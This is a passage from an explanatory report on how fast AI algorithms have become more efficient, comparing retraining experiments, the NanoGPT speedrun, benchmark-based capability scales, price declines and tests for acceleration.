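This disadvantage could distort a comparison between periods. If researchers focused more and more on improvements that help only the best models, progress towards an old target could appear to slow down while progress at the frontier sped up. This may explain the apparent decline from 2.1x to 1.4x a year. The halving times for AlexNet's and ResNet-50's accuracy are similar, at 16 and 17 months, which is some evidence against a strong effect. But ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and its accuracy was also well below the frontier by 2019.

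### Replacing the parts of a small transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and his colleagues retrained language models to try to find the individual innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Researchers trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters on text from the web, then replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. They tested several learning rates after each replacement so that the older component would not be put at a disadvantage by a learning rate chosen for the newer one. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all versions could reach.

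| Change | Saving |
|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs instead of its outputs | 1.87x |
| Adjusting parameters with the AdamW method instead of simple gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Representing word order with rotations instead of fixed waves | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09x |
| A better learning-rate schedule | under 1.05x |

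These savings combine to less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a "retro" one that had four older components. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a total of 3.55x, but the measured total was 1.33x. They suggest that an older component performs worse in a modern design than it did among the components it was made for, so replacing parts one at a time exaggerates the saving from each.

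They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of recurrent network before the transformer. At a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. They added compute savings from other studies of about 2x for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the model for each token), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these savings come to about 76x, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

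### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing factor led Gundlach and colleagues to ask whether the savings were larger in larger training runs. They trained models with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

L − 1.9 = K × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the estimated minimum loss, K and α are constants for each type of model, and a larger α means loss falls faster as compute grows.

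| Type of model | K | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

To find the transformer's advantage, one sets the two losses equal and solves for the compute that the LSTM would need. Writing C_T for the transformer's compute and C_L for the LSTM's:

C_L / C_T = (K_L / K_T)^(1/α_L) × C_T^(α_T/α_L − 1)

For the retro transformer, the last exponent is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by 10^0.33, or 2.1. With the fitted constants, the advantage is about 14x for a run of 10^16 FLOP, 60x at 10^18 and 1,300x at 10^22. If α were the same for both types, the advantage would be the same at every scale. This is nearly the case between the retro and modern transformers, because their exponents differ by only 0.004.

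The second scale-dependent gain came from the Chinchilla paper's better balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the published scaling laws instead of training new models. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical compute budget in 2023, this balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 compared with what Kaplan and colleagues had recommended, and the reduction grows with larger budgets.

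At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a transformer trained according to the earlier advice cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, and innovations whose value doesn't depend on scale cut it by another factor of 2.6. The overall gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated 2.8x a year. Measured in doublings of efficiency, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88%.

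Ho and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of algorithmic progress to the transformer, because they modeled its advantage as the same at every date and scale. They noted that this share could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more compute productively. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments support that possibility and suggest that progress came in bursts, with rare changes of architecture each followed by years of small refinements.

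The size of the total is much less certain than the existence of the effect. The experiments reached only about 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves by another five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP at their measured values, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year.

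Their central estimate has also changed between versions. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930x for the same years, about twice the latest figure. The share of progress from scale-dependent changes has been more stable. It was close to 90% in that abstract, and MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives 91% at the larger compute budgets of 2025.

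The LSTM's settings are another weak point in the comparison. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers but published little about scaling LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tried LSTMs with two layers instead of one and found that they performed worse at every size, so the gap isn't explained by the lack of a second layer.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters even more than they estimate. They treat the saving from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x, but Forethought cites two scaling studies in which the saving grows with compute. It is 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one study and 20x at 10^20 FLOP in the other.

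### How larger training runs raise the measured rate

With an exponent of 0.33, it's possible to calculate how much efficiency would appear to grow if developers adopted the transformer and then discovered nothing further. Suppose an analyst compares each new model with an LSTM:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Saving compared with an LSTM | Measured growth since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
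| 1 | 10^20 | 280x | |
| 2 | 10^21 | 600x | 2.1x |
| 3 | 10^23 | 2,700x | 4.5x |

In year 2, developers use ten times as much compute with the same algorithm. An LSTM falls further behind at the larger scale, so the analyst records efficiency growth of 2.1x. In year 3, developers use a hundred times as much compute as in year 2, and measured growth more than doubles to 4.5x, even though the algorithm is still the same.

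The compute used in real training runs has grown more steadily. If it grows 4.5x a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 60% a year, close to the 63% that Gundlach and colleagues calculate for a series of mixture-of-experts transformers measured against the LSTM. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same series has a constant 2x advantage, so the rate of efficiency growth depends on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

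Steady growth in compute adds the same amount to the measured rate every year, so it can make progress look fast without making it appear to accelerate. Progress appears to accelerate only if compute grows more quickly, as it did around 2018, or if developers adopt an algorithm, like the transformer, whose advantage increases with scale.

This effect is harder to assess for the years since reasoning models appeared. Forethought expects the gains from reinforcement learning to depend on scale, partly because such training works poorly on small models. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the transformer's gains change with compute, but nobody has done the same for reinforcement learning, so researchers cannot yet separate the effect of better reasoning methods from the effect of applying them to larger models.

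### Measuring progress with compute held fixed

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a comparison that a developer could make internally to explain the problem. He wants to know how fast AI systems could improve their own algorithms if the supply of computing hardware hardly grew. Past gains that needed larger training runs are a misleading guide to that.

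In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new model with better algorithms and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The scaling curve for the 2025 algorithms shows that matching the new model with those algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives an efficiency gain of about 3.3x.

The company then trains a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 FLOP, the same amount of compute as in 2025. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the gain is 2.5x. Both comparisons use the same algorithms, so the difference between 3.3x and 2.5x comes entirely from the size of the training run. Davidson guesses that rumours of gains of 10x a year are based on the first type of calculation.

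He still expects the bias to be small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3x in three months, so a new algorithm's advantage increases little before the company measures it. Frequent measurement also removes the continuing effect of old innovations. When a company compares this quarter's algorithms with last quarter's, both use transformers, so the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't affect the result.

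This is a reasonable argument about developers' internal figures, but it depends on a guess about how they produce them. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the matter. Frequent measurement doesn't completely remove the bias, because a company tests the algorithms it finds in December on larger runs than it used for those it found in January, so some of the effect of growing compute remains when it multiplies the quarterly gains into a yearly rate. The argument also doesn't reduce the concern about bias in studies that compare models from 2023 with those from 2012, because their reference models are many years old.

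### The NanoGPT speedrun

Since May 2024, participants in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, have competed to train a small language model to a fixed target as quickly as possible on the same hardware. The rules and records are in a code repository by Keller Jordan and colleagues, *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024).

Participants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text. They can't change the training or test data, but they may change the architecture, the training method, the number of tokens in each batch and the length of the passages. They must also repeat the training enough times to show that the average loss meets the target, with statistical significance of p < 0.01. In the main contest, the model uses about 124 million parameters for each token, like the smallest version of GPT-2.

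| Date | Record (minutes) |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 |
| Early October 2024 | 24.9 |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.0 |
| Late January 2025 | 2.9 |
| July 2025 | about 3 |
| Around October 2025 | 2.3 |
| March 2026 | 1.4 |
| June 2026 | 1.3 |

The record for July 2025 is no faster than the one for January because the organisers changed the timing rules in February, which added about four seconds. The figures for the second half of 2025 come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Wang (2026) reported the latest time, 77.34 seconds, in June.

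Training time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and then hardly changed for about half a year. It roughly halved from February 2025 to March 2026, an efficiency gain of about 2x a year. The series shows a sharp slowdown if it starts in May 2024, but an acceleration if it starts in February 2025.

The early fall is weak evidence of the pace of discovery in 2024. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, classified the contest's first 77 records. The first 20 mostly used techniques already developed elsewhere. The contest started from a deliberately simple copy of a 2019 model, so participants caught up with several years of research within months.

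Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* therefore spreads the 31-fold reduction in training time over the whole period since GPT-2, which gives efficiency growth of about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. Over only the 22 months from the start of the contest to March 2026, the same reduction would be 6.5x a year.

### Looking for a break in the speedrun trend

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a change of slope in several public series, with January 2026 as the most likely date for one. METR compared the plotted trends by eye, without a formal statistical test. For the speedrun, it found little progress from January to August 2025 and regular progress from September onwards, and it judged it unclear whether progress had accelerated.

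METR also examined a similar contest in image recognition, in which participants train a network to 94% accuracy on a set of small images called CIFAR-10. The latest improvements were not unusually large for this contest, and the trend showed no clear change in slope. Both contests cover only public work, so AI companies could be finding improvements at an increasing rate without disclosing them.

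An earlier analysis of the speedrun, published in July, found that the average percentage gain from each new record had stayed about the same since January 2025 (METR, 2026). The gain averaged about 1.3% per record from the retimed record of February 2025 to the 77th record in March 2026. The pace has therefore changed mainly because records arrived more often in some months than in others. Because each gain is so small, a few months with many records can look like a lasting acceleration.

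Training time could also fall because the chips are used more fully, without any reduction in operations. Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record and concluded that fewer operations explained nearly all of the improvement since 2024, with other changes contributing a factor of only about 1.1. These rough estimates suggest that training time is a reasonable proxy for compute within the contest.

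METR cites an estimate by Parker Whitfill that training on the same hardware has become 707 times faster since 2019, including gains from lower-precision arithmetic and more efficient code. Whitfill's estimate of the gain from reducing operations alone is much lower, at 1.6x to 1.7x a year, in line with Gundlach's.

### How far the speedrun represents AI research

METR's April analysis gives four cautions about the contest, mainly for readers who want to know whether AI systems are speeding up research:

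- AI models may have seen useful ideas for the contest in their training data.
- The records include only ideas that worked, so they don't show how many attempts failed.
- Improvements to a model with 124 million parameters may not help one with more than 100 billion.
- Pretraining is only one part of AI development, and faster progress there may not speed up the rest.

The missing failures make a trend harder to judge. If participants made far more attempts after September 2025, records would arrive more often even if each idea had become harder to find. Records could also arrive at a steady pace while participants put in more and more effort.

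There is some direct evidence on how the gains vary with model size. By 18 October 2024, participants had cut the small model's training time by a factor of three to four. Jordan and colleagues applied the methods of that date to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched the original GPT-2 of that size on a test of common-sense reasoning for $233. The standard method cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Gundlach likewise finds similar gains in small and larger models, though slightly bigger in the small ones. Some tricks probably work only at the model size participants tuned them for.

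The speedrun therefore misses the scale-dependent gains that make up most of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for large models, so it is a poor guide to the total gain at the frontier. But for the same reason, growing training runs can't inflate its trend, as they can in studies of frontier models.

Its long-run rate is close to the one from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments at a fixed 10^18 FLOP of compute. They spread their 155x gain at that scale over 2012 to 2023, which gives 1.6x a year. Forethought gets a faster rate because it spreads the same gain over 2017 to 2025.

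The agreement is weaker than it looks because the 155x includes the change from LSTMs to transformers, while the speedrun began with a transformer. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the experiments predict a gain of only 2.85x, whereas the speedrun's average rate implies 6.8x. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun improvements help only in the contest, and that the experiments missed some real innovations from those years.

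Neither figure includes gains from better training data. Gundlach estimates that counting better data, and better use of it, would raise the speedrun's total gain since 2019 from about 30x to 300x, equivalent to raising the annual gain from 1.6x to about 2.2x. This adjustment depends on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2, including how many times it repeated the same text.

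## Estimates from benchmark scores and prices since 2023

The NanoGPT speedrun and the experiments with small transformers leave out nearly everything that developers do to a model after pretraining. Studies of the years since 2023 mostly use benchmark scores, which rise when reinforcement learning makes a model better at reasoning. Researchers estimate how fast the compute needed to train a model to a given score, or the cost of running one, falls. Their estimates for roughly the same years range from about 3x to 60x a year.

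### One scale for models and benchmarks

Benchmarks are awkward for measuring long trends because models outgrow them. Two recent models may both get nearly everything right on an old test, and two old models may both get nearly everything wrong on a new one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues got around this by fitting one equation to 1,324 scores, which 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks:

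score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that Erdil and Besiroglu used for image recognition. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models can be compared without scores on the same benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks together. The group therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

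The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by setting the difficulty of one benchmark to 0 and its α to 1. They used WinoGrande, a test of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and a predicted WinoGrande score of 83%, compared with 2.65 and 93% for GPT-5. Harder benchmarks separate the two models much more clearly.

The equation contains no dates and no compute figures, so any trend over time comes from the scores. From 2023 to 2025, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A single number can't describe a model fully; Claude models, for example, do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

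### From capability to efficiency growth

To find how much of the rise came from better algorithms, Ho and colleagues related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k within families of models trained by one developer with the same methods and data, so that they would not mistake the effect of better algorithms for the effect of more compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units of capability (0.168 × ln 2).

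With k known, they could calculate b for every model. If an older and a newer model have the same capability, then k × ln F_old + b_old = k × ln F_new + b_new, and therefore:

F_old / F_new = e^((b_new − b_old)/k)

Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. By this estimate, better algorithms accounted for a little over half of the yearly rise of 0.55 units.

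The weak point is k, which comes from twelve models by one company. Each family by itself gives a different answer:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Efficiency growth rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5x a year | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4x a year | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20x a year | 7x to 50x |

A low k means extra compute helps little, so in the equation algorithms account for more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their overall range is 1x to 50x a year, where 1x means no progress.

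They also tried other methods on much the same data:

| Method | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, most capable models | 6x a year | 1x to 50x |
| Main method, models with the best algorithms | 9x a year | 3x to 40x |
| Distilled models included | 5x a year | |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7x a year | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| k from all models, models with the best algorithms | 3.5x a year | 2.6x to 4.8x |
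| One regression on compute and date | 20x a year | 7x to 40x |
| Least compute within a band of capability | 10x a year (median) | 2x to 400x |

Estimating k from all models probably gives too low a rate. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the fit attributes to compute some of the gains that came from algorithms. But it uses far more than twelve models. The central estimates for the same period range from 2.7x to 20x a year, a gap as large as most of the supposed differences between periods.

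All but the last of these methods also assume that k stays the same over time, so they leave out any gain that depends on the scale of the training run. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for such a gain.

### What the paper's acceleration test can find

In the same paper, Ho and colleagues describe a method for detecting a sudden acceleration. They fit two straight lines to the capability of the best models over time, estimate the date at which the lines meet from the data, and count an acceleration if the later slope is at least twice the earlier one.

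In tests on invented data with a known change of pace, the method detected a doubling of that pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Detection took about four times as long with four times the baseline noise as with half the baseline noise.

The method also gives many false alarms. In simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it detected every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real one by only 2.6 (1/0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

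On the real data, the lines met in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the group's threshold of 2, but the shortfall matters little because they chose the threshold themselves. Adding sparser data from 2019 to 2022 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the date to mid-2024. Both dates come before the first public reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but the method is too noisy to date a change to within a few months.

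The test uses only capability data, so it can't show how much of a change in slope came from algorithms and how much from compute. If training compute grew 4.5x a year throughout, it would have added 0.25 units of capability a year at k = 0.168. Algorithms would then have added 0.10 units a year before the break and 0.44 after it, and efficiency growth would have risen from 1.8x to 13x a year. If compute grew faster after the break, algorithmic progress sped up by less.

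### The least compute that reaches a given score

Scher's December 2025 study for MIRI measures catch-up progress more directly. He took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For each of several scores, he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time.

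| Score reached | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | 17x |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x |
| 50 | 2 | 2x |
| 55 | 2 | 11x |
| 60 | 2 | 6x |

The median of these rates is 16x a year. Scher also averaged their logarithms, using weights he chose by judgement, and got 57x, which he rounds to 60x. He gave the top three scores no weight. Without the score of 45, the same weights give about 25x.

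That row also shows how the method can go wrong. xAI's Grok 3, which was trained with an enormous amount of compute, was the first model in the data to reach 45. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, reached the same score with far less. The apparent tenfold improvement did not come from algorithms discovered during that week. Ho and colleagues give a similar example in their data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year.

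One critic argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, were responsible for the high estimate. Their developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so the models that caught up with them look unusually efficient. When Scher repeated the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. He had also removed the models on each line one at a time, and the slope at 45 stayed steep without Grok 3. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought it significant that dropping two models could move the average that far.

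A harder problem to answer is that many leading companies don't disclose how much compute they use, so their models are missing from the data. If OpenAI's o1 were included, it would be the first model at Grok 3's level, and it plausibly took less compute, so the line might start lower and fall less steeply.

Errors in the compute estimates also matter more here than in an ordinary regression, because the method selects the models with the lowest estimates. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year because the compute figures for a couple of models were wrong. When Scher used only the estimates that Epoch AI rates as confident, the median was 13x and the weighted average 47x, compared with 70x and 55x when he used all of them. The median is the safer summary of his main analysis, but it too varies with which estimates are included.

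Scher forecast 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13x by September 2026. They disagreed more about what the numbers meant than about the numbers themselves, since the critic expected this measure to overstate real catch-up. Developers increasingly train models for the kinds of questions that appear in benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data.

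Ho and colleagues checked for the first of these effects by comparing capability measured on benchmarks that AI companies report with capability measured on benchmarks they don't. The difference was 0.12 units, or two to three months of progress at the frontier, and was not statistically significant.

A larger difficulty is that reasoning models use more compute when they answer. To check his result, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about one eleventh of the training compute and scored higher. But it produced about seven times as many tokens on the tests, so part of the compute saved in training was used in answering instead. Scher estimates that running the whole index cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

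Scher thinks this matters little for his purpose, because a single dangerous task usually costs little. It matters more for measuring the pace of algorithmic progress, because a model's training compute was a fair guide to the total cost of its performance before 2024 but no longer is for reasoning models.

### The price of a given score

Prices cover the cost that training compute leaves out. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price per token. A reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. They then fitted an equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

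ln(price) = β0 + β1 × ln(score/(1 − score)) + β2 × t

The coefficient β2 gives the change in price over time at a fixed score. The fit excludes any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with only open-weight models. Anyone with suitable chips can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. They then divided the result by the yearly fall in hardware costs, which they estimated at 30%, or a factor of 1.43.

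| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3x | 11.7x |
| Open-weight models | 4.6x | 4.7x |
| Open-weight models, after hardware | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| 90% interval for the last row | 1.5x to 6.8x | 1.4x to 7.9x |

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had only 13 usable data points. The 90% interval for the price decline across all models ran from 0.7x to 32x, and a value below 1x would mean that prices rose.

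The hardware correction makes little difference. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which gives about 3.1x for both benchmarks. The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, not just those that improved on earlier ones, the rate after correcting for hardware was 0.85x for GPQA Diamond and 1.9x for AIME. They suggest that many developers were aiming at other goals, such as speed. The 3x figure therefore describes the cheapest way to get a given score, not the typical new model.

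The rate also depends on the score. Among all models, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and by a factor of 1.7 in the lowest. Erdil and Besiroglu found the same pattern in image recognition.

The price-based estimate of 3x a year may not be comparable with the estimates for training, because a model that is cheaper to run isn't necessarily cheaper to develop. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models that developers distil from them improve too, and eventually reach scores that used to require a large model. If he is right, the 3x depends partly on larger training runs whose compute the estimate leaves out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), however, treats the 3x and the similar pretraining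 rate as two measurements of the same thing that agree, and gives the price figure half the weight in its pooled estimate.

### What else moves prices

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026) reported a faster fall in price, of 13x a year. It tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks over about three years. The price fell 7x to 10x a year for games and puzzles and 16x to 19x for mathematics. For example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004, a fall of about 80x a year, which is far above the average.

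The 13x figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, so it is comparable to the 5x to 12x that Gundlach and colleagues found for all models, not their 3x. It also covers different benchmarks and a longer period. The gap between the two studies is therefore only weak evidence that algorithms improved faster in 2026.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level of performance. It used prices per token, which overstate the saving when newer models write longer answers. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason for their lower figures. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start later, after what may have been an unusually rapid early fall.

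Roodman and Bye found that the price of a score falls at a rate of 75x a year when models have just reached it, but at only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up.

Because of this pattern, the average rate of price decline could rise even if the rate for scores of each age stayed the same. If one in five of the scores in a study is new and the rest are two years old, these rates average about 8x a year. If half are new, they average about 19x. Models reached many new scores after reasoning models appeared, which would raise the average for that period.

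Competition can also lower prices for a while without any technical progress. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* notes that these cuts end once prices reach the competitive level, while innovation could continue for longer. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of a given AIME score fell 2.5 times as fast for all models as for open-weight ones, and they attribute differences of this kind to shrinking profit margins. Companies may also sell below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall in prices came from investors being willing to subsidise users.

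Prices in 2026 are especially hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to 68 cents. But businesses were also moving to cheaper models, which lowers the average price even if no model becomes cheaper. Frontier models' share of their usage dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices and the cost of renting AI chips moved in opposite directions in 2026, so a correction that assumes a steady fall in hardware costs would not suit that year.

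The best available scores have become more expensive even as the price of any given score has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading model on their benchmarks became 3x to 18x more expensive each year. When they held the price constant, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast. Holding the price constant made much less difference for AIME and SWE-bench Verified, possibly because reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of each answer. Studies that count only training compute attribute all of this improvement to algorithms, including the roughly half of the GPQA Diamond gains that came with higher spending on answers.

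### How much reasoning training is worth

It would help to know how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as reasoning training. The capability scale allows a rough calculation. These are estimates that Ho and colleagues give for OpenAI's models in the version of their fit that includes earlier years:

| Model | Version date | Reasoning model | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
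| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 1.62 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | No | 1.76 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 2.08 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 2.48 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 2.61 |

The versions of GPT-4o and o1 are a month apart, but o1 is 0.50 units more capable. At the average k of 0.168, closing that gap with compute alone would take e^(0.50/0.168), or about 20 times as much compute. The k values for the separate LLaMA families give a range of 12 to 65 times. The two models may differ in ways other than reasoning training, and the calculation excludes the compute used for reinforcement learning and o1's longer answers.

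The 20x figure measures a one-time jump between two models, not the rate of improvement before or after it. A jump of that size, spread over two and a half years, would multiply the average yearly rate by 3.3.

Progress may also have become faster with the later models. Capability rose by about 0.55 units a year from o1 to GPT-5, compared with about 0.23 units a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the table's best OpenAI model without reasoning training. But these are a handful of models from one company, and OpenAI could have achieved the later gains by using more compute for reinforcement learning and for each answer, without finding better algorithms.

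Epoch AI says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, but thinks developers have probably made it much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, which would add to the initial jump. Epoch AI also agrees that reinforcement learning lets models solve new tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If so, any single estimate of how much training compute reasoning is worth will depend on how long the model is allowed to think.

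### Amodei's guess of 4x a year

Developers can compare their old and new methods on their own hardware, but they rarely publish the results. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth "maybe ~4x/year", in a passage that Byrnes quotes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Amodei wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements that multiply the value of its compute, often by about 1.2x, sometimes by about 2x and very occasionally by about 10x. Eight 1.2x improvements in a year would be enough to reach 4x.

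Amodei contrasted his guess of 4x a year for language models with the 1.68x a year in his team's 2020 paper, and thought that progress had probably sped up significantly since. The earlier figure matches Hernandez and Brown's rate for image recognition. But their rate for translation before 2020 was already close to 4x a year, so Amodei's guess doesn't clearly show a speedup. Amodei also noted that the 1.68x left out efficiency and hardware, so his 4x may include more than algorithmic progress.

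Byrnes suspects that some of the 4x is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce the share of capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might record a 1.5x improvement in algorithms, although from the outside it only has more chips and uses them as well as before. Byrnes stresses that he has no experience training language models, while Amodei has a great deal.

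*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, defends higher rates. It points out that Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. Muon, a method of adjusting parameters that they didn't test, gives a gain of about 2x by itself. The reply also describes a gain of more than 10x on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without distillation or synthetic data. These examples make Byrnes's low estimate less plausible, but they don't establish a yearly rate. As the retraining experiments showed, innovations can save much less together than their separate savings would suggest.

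## Tests for acceleration in capability measures

Far more models have public benchmark scores than have public training compute figures, so several groups have looked for acceleration in capability. A faster rise in capability is only indirect evidence of faster efficiency growth, because developers can also raise a model's score by using more compute in training or for each answer.

A model's score depends partly on how much compute it uses to answer. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses more compute for each answer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks, the Pro version got 161.7 and the standard version 158.7. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has recently risen by 14 points a year, so the 3-point gap equals about two and a half months of progress.

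### A change of slope in 2024

Using models released up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had risen almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. Ho and colleagues had already found the same month and nearly the same ratio with their own capability scale. Both results rest on much the same benchmark data, so the ECI result adds little to the earlier one.

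METR's time horizon is a more independent measure. It is the length of task, judged by how long a human takes, that a model completes in half of attempts. Analysts usually take its logarithm, because the horizon has grown roughly exponentially. Epoch AI found that growth on this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Both measures show an acceleration in 2024, but the dates differ by half a year and the sizes by a factor of two.

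### Eight curves compared

Fitting a trend that allows one change of slope will often produce a false change when the data are noisy. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the false-alarm rate was 38%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more demanding test, comparing how well different kinds of curves predicted the capabilities of models not used to fit them.

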